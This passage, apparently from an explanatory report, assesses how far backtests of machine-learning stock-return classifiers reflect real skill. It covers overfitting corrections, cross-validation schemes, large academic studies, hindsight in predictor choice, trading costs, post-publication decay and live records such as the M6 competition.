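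The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from the number of splits. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error below 0.0045 for 16 blocks, but they treat the 12,870 splits as independent even though all of them reuse the same blocks. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticizes the original paper for neglecting how strongly the out-of-sample halves correlate. In *Backtesting and Validation*, strategies without skill typically give values from 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the random seed and the choice of splits, so the Tokyo study's value of 0.58 is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

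The probability of backtest overfitting may add little to the deflated Sharpe ratio for recognizing real edges. In simulated markets, Santoni and colleagues found that the deflated Sharpe ratio alone ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without it 98.8% of the time. Their full score, which also uses the probability of backtest overfitting and three other checks, did so 98.9% of the time.

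### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation rearranges returns that the builder already has, while combinatorial purged cross-validation, which López de Prado proposed, retrains the models in every split. The builder divides the history into *N* groups. For every choice of *k* groups, the builder tests on those *k* and trains on the rest, with purging and an embargo at the edges of the test groups.

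If the data is divided into six groups and two are used for testing at a time, there are 15 splits. Each group is in the test set in five of them, so every date has five sets of predictions. *Time Series Cross Validation*, a teaching page, explains how to join these into full backtest paths. This gives five paths, while a walk-forward test gives only one. The five paths show how much the result depends on the training data, but they all cover the same market history, so the spread of their Sharpe ratios does not reflect most of the market noise.

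Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024) compared combinatorial purged cross-validation with walk-forward testing and other forms of cross-validation on simulated markets, where the researchers control how prices behave. The combinatorial method had a lower probability of backtest overfitting and a better deflated Sharpe ratio, while walk-forward testing was weaker at preventing false discoveries. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* reports this finding but still bases its own method on walk-forward testing.

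Simulated markets may favor the method because the rules that generate their prices stay fixed. Even if calm and turbulent periods alternate, a model can learn the same patterns from later data as from earlier data. Training on later data then adds to the sample with little downside, provided that purging removes the overlapping labels. With six groups, every model in the combinatorial test trains on about two thirds of the history. In an expanding walk-forward test that starts after the first group, the models train on half of the history on average, and the first model trains on only a sixth.

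Li shows that if a test covers the whole history while every model trains on two thirds of it, at least one split must use future data amounting to two thirds of the history. Here that happens in all five splits that test on group 1, because their four training groups all come later. Li also proves that the distance between training and test rows limits the harm from short-lived dependence between dates, however much future data is used, so a gap can remove nearly all of that harm. But a gap can't help when the market changes, because the model has already trained on the later conditions.

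The comparison therefore supports using the method to choose among models when the market's behavior is stable, but it is weaker evidence of how much a chosen model would have earned. Santoni and colleagues use the method to guide their trading platform's search for good settings. They note that the winning setting's score is still the best of many noisy estimates, even though each estimate came from held-out data.

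### The model confidence set

A builder can keep every candidate that the data can't distinguish from the best. The model confidence set, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011, starts with all the candidates and tests whether they perform equally well. If the test rejects equal performance, the procedure removes the worst candidate and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. The remaining set should contain the best candidate with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. When the data are weak, the set stays large, which means the backtest can't identify a single best candidate.

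Aparicio and López de Prado, in *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, tested the method on simulated trading strategies. They found that it was not robust to multiple testing and needed a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be usable. The Sharpe ratios it required are rare. They put the S&P 500's ratio at 0.38 for 1996–2014 and note that even the best hedge funds typically average below 2. The two versions of the test they tried also gave different results, and one version's results were inconsistent.

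Their strategies were independent, which makes a given gap in expected return harder to detect than it would be between versions of one classifier. The test uses differences in returns, which are less noisy when the strategies are similar. If two strategies are equally volatile and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what it would be for independent strategies, so detecting a given gap takes about a tenth of the data. But versions that similar usually have small gaps in expected return too, and a gap half as large takes four times as much data to detect.

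## The case for real skill from large studies

A backtest of a few years can rarely separate skill from luck. The strongest evidence that models can forecast relative returns comes from studies that cover almost every listed US company and test forecasts over three or four decades, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Critics instead argue that the predictors were chosen with hindsight, that the gains come mainly from small companies, and that the results change a great deal with the design of the model.

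### Thirteen models and thirty test years

Most later work builds on *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2018). Gu, Kelly and Xiu used monthly returns for nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016, with an average of more than 6,200 a month. For each stock, they collected 94 characteristics from the research literature, such as company size and past returns. They also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight economic indicators, so that a model could learn, for example, that size matters more when share prices are generally low. Adding 74 industry markers brought the total to 920 features.

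The researchers first trained the models on data from 1957–1974, chose settings on a validation window covering the next twelve years, and tested on 1987–2016. Every year they refitted the models, adding a year to the training data and moving the validation window forward. They used quarterly accounting data with a lag of at least four months and annual data with a lag of at least six.

Their models forecast next month's return instead of a class, but the portfolios work like a classifier's. Each month they bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, weighting stocks by market value. The out-of-sample R² in the table is the percentage by which a model reduced squared errors compared with forecasting that every stock would earn the cash rate. The alphas adjust for the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum factors.

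| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² | Annual Sharpe ratio | Monthly alpha (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 3 features | 0.16% | 0.61 | 0.39% (2.8) |
| Elastic net, a linear model that drops weak features | 0.11% | 0.39 | −0.23% (−0.9) |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 | 1.20% (4.0) |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.81 | 0.66% (3.1) |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 0.40% | 1.20 | 1.52% (4.9) |
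| Neural network, 4 layers | 0.39% | 1.35 | 1.76% (6.0) |

An ordinary linear regression on all 920 features had an R² of −3.46%, because it fitted mostly noise. Blitz, Hoogteijling and colleagues (2023) argue that machine learning should do better because it can handle large sets of features and find nonlinear patterns and interactions that nobody specified in advance. Gu and colleagues credit the interactions. A model that allowed curved relationships but no interactions did no better than the linear models. In their three-layer network, last month's losers recovered most strongly among small companies, while momentum over the past year was strongest among large ones.

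The forecasts were also good across the whole range of stocks. When Gu and colleagues sorted stocks into ten groups by the four-layer network's forecasts, the average realized return rose from each group to the next, from −0.52% a month in the lowest to 1.75% in the highest. A model that had only picked a few winning stocks by luck would be unlikely to rank all ten groups correctly.

### How an R² of 0.4% can pay

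Suppose a stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 15%, above the typical 10% because the sample includes many small companies, and that all of the 0.4% R² comes from telling good stocks from bad ones. R² is the share of the variance that the forecasts explain, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √0.004 × 15%, or 0.95 percentage points. If they follow a normal distribution, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom tenth 1.75 below it. The expected gap in returns between the two groups is then 2 × 1.75 × 0.95, or 3.3 points a month.

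For one pair of stocks, the noise swamps that gap, but much of it averages out as the portfolio grows. The last two columns assume that the stocks' shared movements, which don't average out, have a standard deviation of 5 points a month:

| Stocks on each side | Noise, independent stocks | Annual Sharpe ratio | Noise, with shared movements | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 points | 0.5 | 21.8 points | 0.5 |
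| 10 | 6.7 points | 1.7 | 8.4 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 5.4 | 5.4 points | 2.1 |
| 600 | 0.9 points | 13.3 | 5.1 points | 2.3 |

The portfolio based on Gu and colleagues' four-layer network earned an average of 2.26% a month with a standard deviation of 5.80%, for an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. With equal amounts invested in every stock, it earned 3.33% a month, with a ratio of 2.45.

An investor who makes only one bet at a time needs a much higher R². Gu and colleagues use a formula by Campbell and Thompson for an investor who times a single portfolio, with all figures monthly:

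new Sharpe ratio = √((old Sharpe ratio² + R²) / (1 − R²))

The S&P 500 had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51 in the test years, and the three-layer network forecast the index's monthly return with an R² of 1.80%. According to the formula, using these forecasts would raise the Sharpe ratio only to about 0.7.

The R² of 0.4% probably overstates the models' ability to rank stocks, because the benchmark is a forecast of zero. The average stock earned roughly 0.7% a month above cash in the test years, so forecasting 0.7% for every stock in every month would have produced an R² of about 0.2% without distinguishing between stocks. If half of the network's R² came from capturing this average return, the gap in the example would fall from 3.3 to 2.4 points. The problem grows with the forecast horizon. For annual returns, a constant forecast would score about 2.6% under the same assumptions, and the four-layer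 network scored 3.6%. Gu and colleagues read the higher annual figures as a sign that the models capture long-lasting sources of return, but most of the increase may come from the zero benchmark.

Long-short portfolios avoid the problem because the average return of all stocks cancels out, which is one reason to judge such models by their portfolios. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) also favors portfolio measures, since the achievable R² is close to zero and a model can score well by moving its predictions toward the historical average.

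### A classifier with three classes

Bai and Pukthuanthong (2025) tested classifiers in *Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Allocation*. They labeled a stock an outperformer if its return was in the top tenth of all stocks that month, an underperformer if it was in the bottom tenth, and a midperformer otherwise. The data covered 24,136 US stocks from 1962 to 2021, with 102 characteristics for each, plus its industry and its class in the previous month. The researchers averaged the class probabilities estimated by a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees.

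Their portfolio bought the 10% of stocks most likely to outperform and sold short the 10% most likely to underperform. They left out stocks that appeared on both lists, which can happen because a volatile company is more likely than a stable one to finish at either extreme. A model can therefore get many labels right by predicting volatility, but a long-short portfolio earns money only if the model also gets the direction right.

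The test ran from 1983 to 2021, and the researchers retrained the models only once every ten years. The models that made the forecasts for 1992 had trained on data that ended in 1977. For comparison, Bai and Pukthuanthong also trained the same three types of model to forecast returns directly:

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, all stocks | 1.67 | 3.35 |
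| Return forecasts, all stocks | 0.74 | 2.73 |
| Classifiers, larger half of companies | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| Return forecasts, larger half of companies | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Whole market | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The classifiers beat the return forecasts in every comparison. This may be because a few very large gains can dominate the training of a model that minimizes squared errors, whereas in classification a 50% gain and a 500% gain get the same label.

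Some of Bai and Pukthuanthong's figures are hard to reconcile. A long-short portfolio's alpha should equal the long side's alpha minus the short side's when both sides are regressed on the same factors. With five factors, they report an alpha of 0.7% a month for the predicted outperformers and −0.5% for the predicted underperformers, which implies 1.2% for the long-short portfolio, but they report 2.7%. Larger positions could explain the difference without changing the Sharpe ratio, but they would make the alpha look about twice as large as it should. Among the larger companies, the three classifiers each earned about 1% a month, with value-weighted Sharpe ratios of 0.68 to 0.93, yet the portfolio based on their average earned 3%. The individual ratios may be the safer guide to how well the method works for larger companies.

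### Long records and hindsight

The defenders' best argument is the length of the records. A Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over 30 years has a t-statistic of 7.4, and a ratio of 1.67 over 39 years has a t-statistic of 10.4. Even a huge search would not produce such results by luck. If researchers tried a million independent strategies that had no skill over 30 years, the best would have an expected ratio of about 0.9.

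This argument rules out luck in the search but not hindsight. The Systematically Biased newsletter post *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* points out that Gu and colleagues used all 94 characteristics throughout the test, including for years before researchers had identified some of them.

Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, compared more than a thousand models. Restricting the models to predictors that researchers had already published lowered the portfolios' returns by 0.52 percentage points a month, about a quarter of what the best models earned, according to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. The restriction may be slightly too strict, because some investors probably knew of a pattern before anyone published it. The signals that Li and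 colleagues built without a curated list also earned lower returns, though these were still statistically significant.

### Agreement between models and between countries

Gu and colleagues' linear models, trees and neural networks all relied most on recent price trends, followed by measures of how easily a stock trades, its volatility and its valuation. As a check, the researchers added five random characteristics that behaved like real ones but had no connection to future returns. These ranked among the least useful features in the models.

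The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one type of model. It is much weaker evidence that the patterns will last, because every model trained on the same returns. The random characteristics can't settle that question either, because a predictor may have become famous by working by chance for decades, and a newly generated random series has no such history. The researchers also measured importance on the training data, where a lucky predictor would look useful.

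The case for complex models is weaker than the case for the predictors. When Gu and colleagues compared the forecast errors of each pair of models, the four-layer network beat the linear regression with three features. But the t-statistic for the difference was 2.36, below the 2.64 they required after allowing for twelve comparisons.

Evidence from other countries is a more direct test for hindsight. Researchers discovered many of the predictors in US data, so the success of those predictors elsewhere can't come from selecting them on the same returns. The studies that Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach reviewed include two on developed markets worldwide, one on emerging markets and one on China, and work of this kind has generally favored machine learning over traditional models. But these studies aren't fully independent of the US ones, because share prices in different countries partly move together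 and later researchers could choose methods that had already succeeded in the United States. Studies that found nothing abroad may also have been harder to publish. The Tokyo study's test was too short for its weak results to refute the foreign evidence.

### Large and small companies

Small companies account for much of the gain. When Gu and colleagues removed companies smaller than the New York Stock Exchange's 20th percentile, the Sharpe ratio of the four-layer network's equal-weighted portfolio fell from 2.45 to 1.69. In Bai and Pukthuanthong's study, keeping only the larger half of companies cut the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio by more than half. That half still contained roughly 2,700 companies in an average month, more than five times as many as the S&P 500.

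Gu and colleagues reply that their forecasts were more accurate for large companies. The three-layer network had an R² of 0.70% for the 1,000 largest stocks and 0.45% for the 1,000 smallest, which they take as reassurance that the models don't merely exploit stocks that are hard to trade. But R² measures predictability relative to a stock's own noise, while profit depends on the size of the predicted differences in return. If monthly returns had a standard deviation of 8% for large stocks and 20% for small ones, the forecasts would have standard deviations of 0.67 and 1.34 percentage points. The small stocks would then offer twice the return despite their lower R².

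Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba tested eight machine-learning models with 153 characteristics on data from 1972 to 2020. They found that the models worked well for short horizons, small companies and the early years, but gave disappointing results otherwise (Quantpedia, *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies*). CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting* reports that long-short portfolios based on monthly forecasts earned alphas of 10.2% to 19.2% a year before costs, and those based on annual forecasts earned 4.1% to 9.8%. For large companies in 2001–2020, it reports alphas between −3.7% and −0.4% for the portfolios based on annual forecasts.

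The evidence of skill in predicting large companies' stocks is therefore more limited, and it comes mainly from monthly forecasts. Using these forecasts requires frequent trading, so how much of the gain is left depends heavily on trading costs.

### A thousand ways to build the model

Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach examined how much a study's result depends on decisions that researchers could reasonably have made differently. They varied seven such decisions, which CXO Advisory lists: the algorithm (eleven options), the definition of the return to predict (three options) and five yes-or-no choices. They built a model for each of the 1,056 combinations and tested them all on US stocks from 1987 to 2021.

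The long-short portfolios earned between 0.13% and 1.98% a month before costs, and their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.08 to 1.82, according to Robeco's *Better by design* (2024). The best and worst designs differed in almost every choice:

| Design choice | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Average of all nonlinear models | Random forest |
| Return to predict | Return above the market's | Return adjusted for market exposure |
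| Predictors used only after publication | No | Yes |
| Reduced set of features | No | Yes |
| Training window | Expanding | Rolling |
| Smallest companies in training data | Left out | Included |
| Value of $1 invested in 1987 by 2021 | $2,652 | $0.94 |

All 1,056 portfolios had a positive average monthly return, but this is limited evidence of skill because they share the same market history. Picking the luckiest portfolio can't explain the best result, because the best of 1,000 independent models without skill would have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of only about 0.55 over 35 years. However, the best portfolio used predictors before anyone had published them, so part of its advantage is hindsight.

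The spread between designs was 1.59 times the ordinary standard error, which reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of months. If the two are independent sources of uncertainty, the total is √(1 + 1.59²), or 1.88 times the ordinary standard error. As a rough guide, this would cut the t-statistic of Gu and colleagues' best alpha from 6.0 to 3.2, slightly above the threshold of 3 that Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed.

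In the same comparison, models that predicted a continuous return did better than models that predicted categories, the opposite of Bai and Pukthuanthong's result. Neither study settles whether a classifier is the right tool, because both compared the two approaches on the test period itself, and the two studies defined their categories and portfolios differently.

### Settings that decide the result in advance

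The choice of hyperparameters is less visible. These are settings that the builder fixes before training, such as the number of layers in a network or the depth of a tree. The builder usually chooses them by trying a range of values on validation data. In *Overhyped?*, Timmermann presented a study of these settings using a large set of US stocks. Some choices virtually guaranteed good out-of-sample forecasts and others poor ones. Many published studies don't explain how researchers chose the ranges.

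The range matters because validation can only pick the best value in it. If every tree in the range is deep enough to memorize noise, the chosen tree will memorize noise too. A researcher who has learned from earlier papers which ranges work can include only good values, and the backtest will then show better results than an investor could have achieved in 1987.

Timmermann also reports that validation on past data doesn't fully solve the problem, perhaps because validation periods are too short. Gu and colleagues' four-layer network beat the linear regression with a t-statistic of 2.36 over 30 years. An equally large advantage would give an expected t-statistic of about 1.5 over a 12-year validation period, and about 1.0 over the five years that Bai and Pukthuanthong used. Two settings of the same network usually differ by less than the network and the regression did, so validation often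 can't tell which setting is better.

The resulting instability appears in Bai and Pukthuanthong's study, where validation selected a network with one layer of 16 neurons for the first decade, one layer of 8 for each of the next two, and five layers for the last. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, the batch size (the number of rows a network processes before it adjusts its weights) mattered far more than other settings.

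Gu and colleagues tested how much performance falls when an investor doesn't know in advance which model will be best. Each year, they picked the model with the best validation score and used it for the next year's forecasts. The rule picked the four-layer network only once in 30 years. The rule's value-weighted Sharpe ratio was 1.23, compared with 1.35 for the four-layer network, which turned out best in the test. An investor could not have known that in 1987, but the difference is small, which supports the case for real skill. Averaging the portfolios of eleven methods, with no selection, gave 1.33. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach also found that averages of several models did better than single algorithms, so averaging is a reasonable way to handle the problem of choosing a design.

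Averaging doesn't help when a design contains a rule that happened to suit the period. Nagel (2025) studied a strategy for timing the whole market, based on a model with an extremely large number of parameters. The strategy's long success came from a simple rule that followed recent price trends and adjusted for volatility. When Nagel applied the method to artificial data in which trends reversed, it produced the same rule and performed poorly, so the model had not learned the rule from the data. The same test would be useful for stock classifiers, whose most important features are also price trends.

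### Wider data or more complex models

In a 2025 paper described by Systematically Biased, Esakia and Goltz tried to separate the sources of the gains. They compared a linear model with a three-layer neural network, giving each either a short list of well-known characteristics, such as size and momentum, or all 94. They tested all four versions in three increasingly realistic settings. The standard setting resembled most published studies. The intermediate setting removed very small companies and added each characteristic only when it became publicly known. The realistic setting also deducted trading costs.

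The network with all 94 characteristics earned 3.63% a month in the standard setting and 0.79% in the realistic one. In the realistic setting with the short list, the linear model earned −0.07% a month and the network 0.14%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With all 94 characteristics, the network's advantage over the linear model was significant only at the 10% level. Moving from the linear model with the short list to the network with all 94 characteristics added 0.86 percentage points a month, significant at the 1% level, and most of that gain seems to have come from the wider set of characteristics.

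These results suggest modest skill. After corrections for hindsight and tiny companies and an allowance for costs, the gain was 0.79% a month, or more than 9% a year, but it came partly from selling stocks short. When Esakia and Goltz allowed only purchases, as in the invented classifier's portfolio, the gains from complexity were smaller still and no longer significant.

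## What remains after costs, publication and live trading

Esakia and Goltz's network earned 0.79% a month in their realistic setting, about a fifth of its return in the standard one. A backtested gain can shrink like this for three reasons. The pattern may have come from luck or hindsight and never existed outside the test data. Other investors may have found a real pattern and traded on it until it disappeared. Or the pattern may still exist but cost more to trade than it earns.

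The timing and form of the loss help distinguish these causes. A lucky result disappears as soon as the original test period ends, whether or not other investors learn of it. Competition usually takes longer to lower returns and should have the largest effect in stocks that are cheap to trade. Trading costs reduce only the return after costs.

### After the original sample ends

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared 173 published predictors of stock returns with predictors found by a mechanical search. They divided each of 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, by one of 65 others. They also divided the yearly change in each item by the previous year's value of one of the 65. This gave about 29,000 ratios, built without economic reasoning. For each published predictor, they found the ratios with a t-statistic above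 2 in the years the original paper studied. They then scaled every long-short portfolio to earn 1% a month in those years and measured what it earned afterward.

The published predictors kept 52% of their original return and the mined ratios 50%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month.

Luck alone can't explain these figures. If none of the ratios had any predictive power, about 1,300 of them would still have had t-statistics above 2 or below -2, but their later returns would have averaged zero. The original results can't be taken at face value either, since half of the return disappeared. The researchers who published the predictors also seem to have added little by choosing them, because a program that used no economics did almost as well. Similarly, someone building a stock classifier can find real patterns by searching widely through accounting data, but should expect to keep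 only about half of the return from the search period, before trading costs.

It is harder to tell how much of the lost half was luck and how much was competition. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann looked for the accounting items that best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. The top 20 all belonged to themes that academics also wrote about, most of them years or decades later, such as share issuance, inventory growth and heavy investment. Portfolios based on these items earned as much on average between 1981 and 2004 as they had before 1981, but typically only 20% to 50% of that after 2004. If luck had produced much of the original return, returns should have fallen in 1981. They fell more than twenty years later, when trading was cheaper and many investors could have read the research, so competition is the better explanation for these items.

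Other results are more consistent with luck. For both kinds of predictor, returns rose toward the end of the original sample, as they would if researchers tend to study patterns that have recently done well. The average return then declined over the next five years and leveled off. This decline could reflect gradual competition, but a sudden drop would look the same because the researchers plotted a trailing five-year average.

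Another test put a limit on the time available for competition. Every June, the researchers sorted all the ratios into five groups by their portfolios' returns over the past 30 years, and measured each group's return over the following year:

| Group | Weighting of stocks | Past 30 years, per month | Next year, per month | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest past returns | Equal | −0.59% | −0.47% | 20% |
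| Highest past returns | Equal | 0.21% | 0.15% | 32% |
| Lowest past returns | By company size | −0.38% | −0.16% | 58% |
| Highest past returns | By company size | 0.25% | 0.06% | 75% |

Negative returns are as useful as positive ones because an investor can swap the stocks bought and the stocks sold short. Most of the return remained a year later when companies were weighted equally, but most of it was gone when larger companies were weighted more heavily. Some of that loss may reflect earlier competition, since a 30-year average includes early years when returns were higher. Still, an investor who can trade only large companies should expect to lose far more than half of the return.

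### What trading costs take

None of these figures includes costs. A simple formula shows how much costs matter:

cost per period = (share of the portfolio sold + share bought) × cost per trade

Suppose the invented classifier replaces 30 of its 50 stocks every quarter, selling 60% of the portfolio and buying the same amount. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, trading costs 0.12% of the portfolio a quarter, or about half a percentage point a year. The classifier's alpha was 0.9 points a year, so a cost of 0.19% per trade would eliminate it.

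Strategies that trade every few days are much more sensitive to trading costs. *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network* (2026) replicated a strategy that groups stocks whose prices usually move together, bets that those that have moved apart will converge, and adjusts its holdings every three days. Between 2000 and 2024, the replication returned 8.27% a year before costs and −0.46% at a cost of 0.05% per trade. That drop is about 0.1% for each of some 84 adjustments a year, which implies that the strategy traded about twice its capital each time. The original version of the strategy fell from 10.24% to 2.44%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 6.48%. Costs did not make the predictions any worse, but they reduced both versions' returns below the fund's.

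The cost per trade also rises with the amount invested, because large orders move the price against the buyer. Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month before costs, pays 0.2% in fees and spreads, and loses another 0.1% to price movement for every $100 million invested:

| Money invested | Net return per month | Profit per month |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.7% | $0.7 million |
| $400 million | 0.4% | $1.6 million |
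| $700 million | 0.1% | $0.7 million |
| $800 million | 0% | 0 |

Most backtests assume trades too small to move the price, so their results apply only to small-scale trading. A classifier may therefore have real skill and still be of no use to a large fund.

Model design can reduce these costs. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in investing, describes work by Jensen and colleagues, who found that models trained only to predict returns tend to pick up short-lived signals that are expensive to trade. Including trading costs in the training objective changes which information the model uses. Combining signals also reduces costs. If one signal calls for buying $100 of a stock and another for selling $60, combining them cuts the amount traded from $160 to $40.

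### Nine models under modern conditions

In *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov estimated how much of a typical machine-learning backtest's return remains after all these corrections. They trained nine models on up to 320 published predictors of US stock returns: two linear models, six neural networks and an average of the networks. Like Gu and colleagues, they formed long-short portfolios that traded monthly and weighted stocks by company size.

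They began with a conventional backtest from 2000 onward and no trading costs, then made three changes. They started the test in 2005, when trading conditions were closer to today's. They gave the models each predictor only after its publication, which left 137 in the first year. And they subtracted trading costs, estimated from the gap between the prices at which investors could actually buy and sell. The average effects were:

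| Change | Reduction in Sharpe ratio | Reduction in monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Only predictors already published | 26% | 0.46 points |
| Test starts in 2005 | 11% | 0.34 points |
| Trading costs | 15% | 0.23 points |

The total reduction in the paper averages about 57%, slightly more than the sum of the three parts. Waiting for publication had the largest effect, and it combines two of the causes. It removes the hindsight of using predictors before anyone had found them, and leaves the models with predictors that other investors could already read about. Costs, which often get the most attention, accounted for less than a quarter of the lost return.

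The declines varied widely around the average. One feedforward network lost 92% of its Sharpe ratio, and most strategies ended up with a lower ratio than the market over the same years. The best model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes data in sequence and retains information from earlier steps. It lost only 23% and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.94 before costs and 0.84 after.

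Over the 17 test years, a ratio of 0.84 has a t-statistic of about 3.5. On average, the best of nine independent models without skill would reach only about 0.37, so choosing the best of nine can't explain the result. This is some of the better evidence that a model can retain useful skill after costs. But the researchers also chose which types of network to test, and they picked these because earlier papers had reported good results with them on data that overlap with the test. Few investors in 2005 would have used an LSTM to pick stocks. In an earlier draft, Azevedo and colleagues reported a ratio of 1.11 before costs for the same network. The later version averages five training runs for each model, which suggests that part of the original figure was training noise.

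Avramov, Cheng and Metzker are more pessimistic in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*. According to Azevedo and colleagues, they argue that machine-learning strategies earn their profits from hard-to-trade stocks and in periods when mispricing is hard to trade against, and that high turnover reduces the gains. They tested this with restrictions such as excluding the smallest 20% of companies.

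Despite their different conclusions, the two teams agree that the models favor stocks that have been hard to trade. When Azevedo and colleagues applied similar restrictions to their own models, turnover and costs fell, but in most cases gross returns fell by about as much. They base their case for profitability instead on weighting stocks by size and on the sharp fall in trading costs over the past two decades. They estimated costs of 0.20 to 0.25 percentage points a month, even though the portfolios replaced 60% to 70% of their stocks every month.

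That estimate may be too low for a large investor, because the gap between buying and selling prices doesn't cover the full effect of large orders or the fees for borrowing shares to sell short. Swedroe reports that trading costs in Esakia and Goltz's study reduced the return from about 1.45% to 0.79% a month. That reduction of 0.66 percentage points is almost three times Azevedo and colleagues' average cost, and costs that high would have left several of the nine models with little or no return.

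The type of signal also matters. According to Quantpedia, Cakici and colleagues found that models forecasting one month ahead draw largely on measures of how hard a stock is to trade, while models forecasting a year ahead rely more on valuation, profitability and investment. Investors would therefore have to earn the monthly models' higher alphas in the stocks that cost the most to trade. Azevedo and colleagues' best network was unusual in relying mainly on company accounts and earnings announcements, which may help explain why it lost so little.

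In the most recent retest, Janisch, Dreyer and colleagues reran elastic nets and neural networks from well-known studies on other samples and on data extended through 2023. The models' gains weakened in recent samples, especially after 2020, and came mostly from small stocks that are hard to trade, according to CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction* (2026), which summarizes the preliminary paper, "All Sizzle, No Steak!"

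These results are before costs, so costs can't explain the decline. Competition, hindsight in the original studies, or chance could. Chance is possible because the data cover only about three years after 2020, and a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.35, the figure for Gu and colleagues' best network, would show a ratio below 0.4 in about one three-year period in twenty. The weak recent years are a reason to lower estimates of current skill, but they don't establish that it is gone.

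### Backtests compared with what came next

All of these studies simulate trading on past data, and the researchers could look at the test years while designing them. Records that begin after the model was fixed avoid that problem.

Investment banks sell clients strategies that follow fixed trading rules, usually with a backtest at launch. Alpha Architect (2018) describes a study of 215 such strategies in which the median strategy performed 73% worse live than in its backtest. This drop is larger than the 50% Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found, perhaps because banks have a commercial reason to launch whichever version has the best backtest.

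*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests ran from 2010 until each user deployed the algorithm in early 2015. The researchers then ran the same algorithms on prices from June 2015 to February 2016 and included estimated trading costs.

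The backtested Sharpe ratio explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, and backtested annual returns had a slightly negative correlation with later ones. Backtested volatility predicted later volatility much better, with an R² of 0.67. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms that had been backtested more often, as one would expect if repeated testing led developers to keep lucky versions.

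The R² of 1% to 2% is weak evidence that the backtests were overfitted or worthless, because a nine-month follow-up would give a low figure even for honest backtests. Measurement noise alone gives Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 0.45 in a five-year backtest and 1.15 in a nine-month follow-up. If that noise were independent across algorithms, none were overfitted, and their true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the R² would be about 2%. With a five-year follow-up, it would be about 10%. The link between the number of backtests and the later shortfall is much better evidence of overfitting.

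Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict an algorithm's later Sharpe ratio from many features of its backtest. The best model had an R² of 0.17, and a portfolio of the ten algorithms it ranked highest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the ten with the highest backtested Sharpe ratios. But both Sharpe ratios come from nine months in a single rising market, so each is uncertain by more than 2 in either direction, and the researchers tried several techniques on the same data.

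### The M6 competition

The M6 competition, the sixth in a series of forecasting contests, tested forecasts and portfolios on future prices. According to *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), it covered 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds. Teams chose portfolios and predicted which fifth of the 100 assets each one would rank in by return. The prediction task is a classification problem much like the invented classifier's. *The M6 Forecasting Competition* presents the contest as a contribution to the debate about whether markets are efficient.

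The contest ended in February 2023. Of the 161 teams that took part in all twelve months, 54 earned more than an equal-weighted portfolio of the 100 assets, which lost 1.1%. Most teams also had lower risk-adjusted returns than randomly selected portfolios.

The winners' results are weak evidence of skill. If 161 independent teams had no skill, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 after one year. The teams' portfolios partly moved together, so the true figure is lower, but it is still high enough to make a lucky winner look highly skilled. Prizes also give teams a reason to take unusual or extreme positions in order to finish first. *M6 Investment Challenge* derives the strategy that gives a team the best chance of a top rank and compares it with the portfolios that teams submitted. A fund manager who wants to keep clients for decades would not invest that way, so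 the contest is a better test of forecasting than of how a careful investor would use the forecasts.

### Funds run by machine learning

Funds invest real money, so their returns include costs that a simulation may leave out. *A review of machine learning experiments in equity investment decision-making* (Buczynski, Cuzzolin and Sahakian, 2021) compares the records of several such funds with 27 academic experiments. In at least 15 of the experiments, researchers tried more than one version of a model in the test phase, with a median of five versions.

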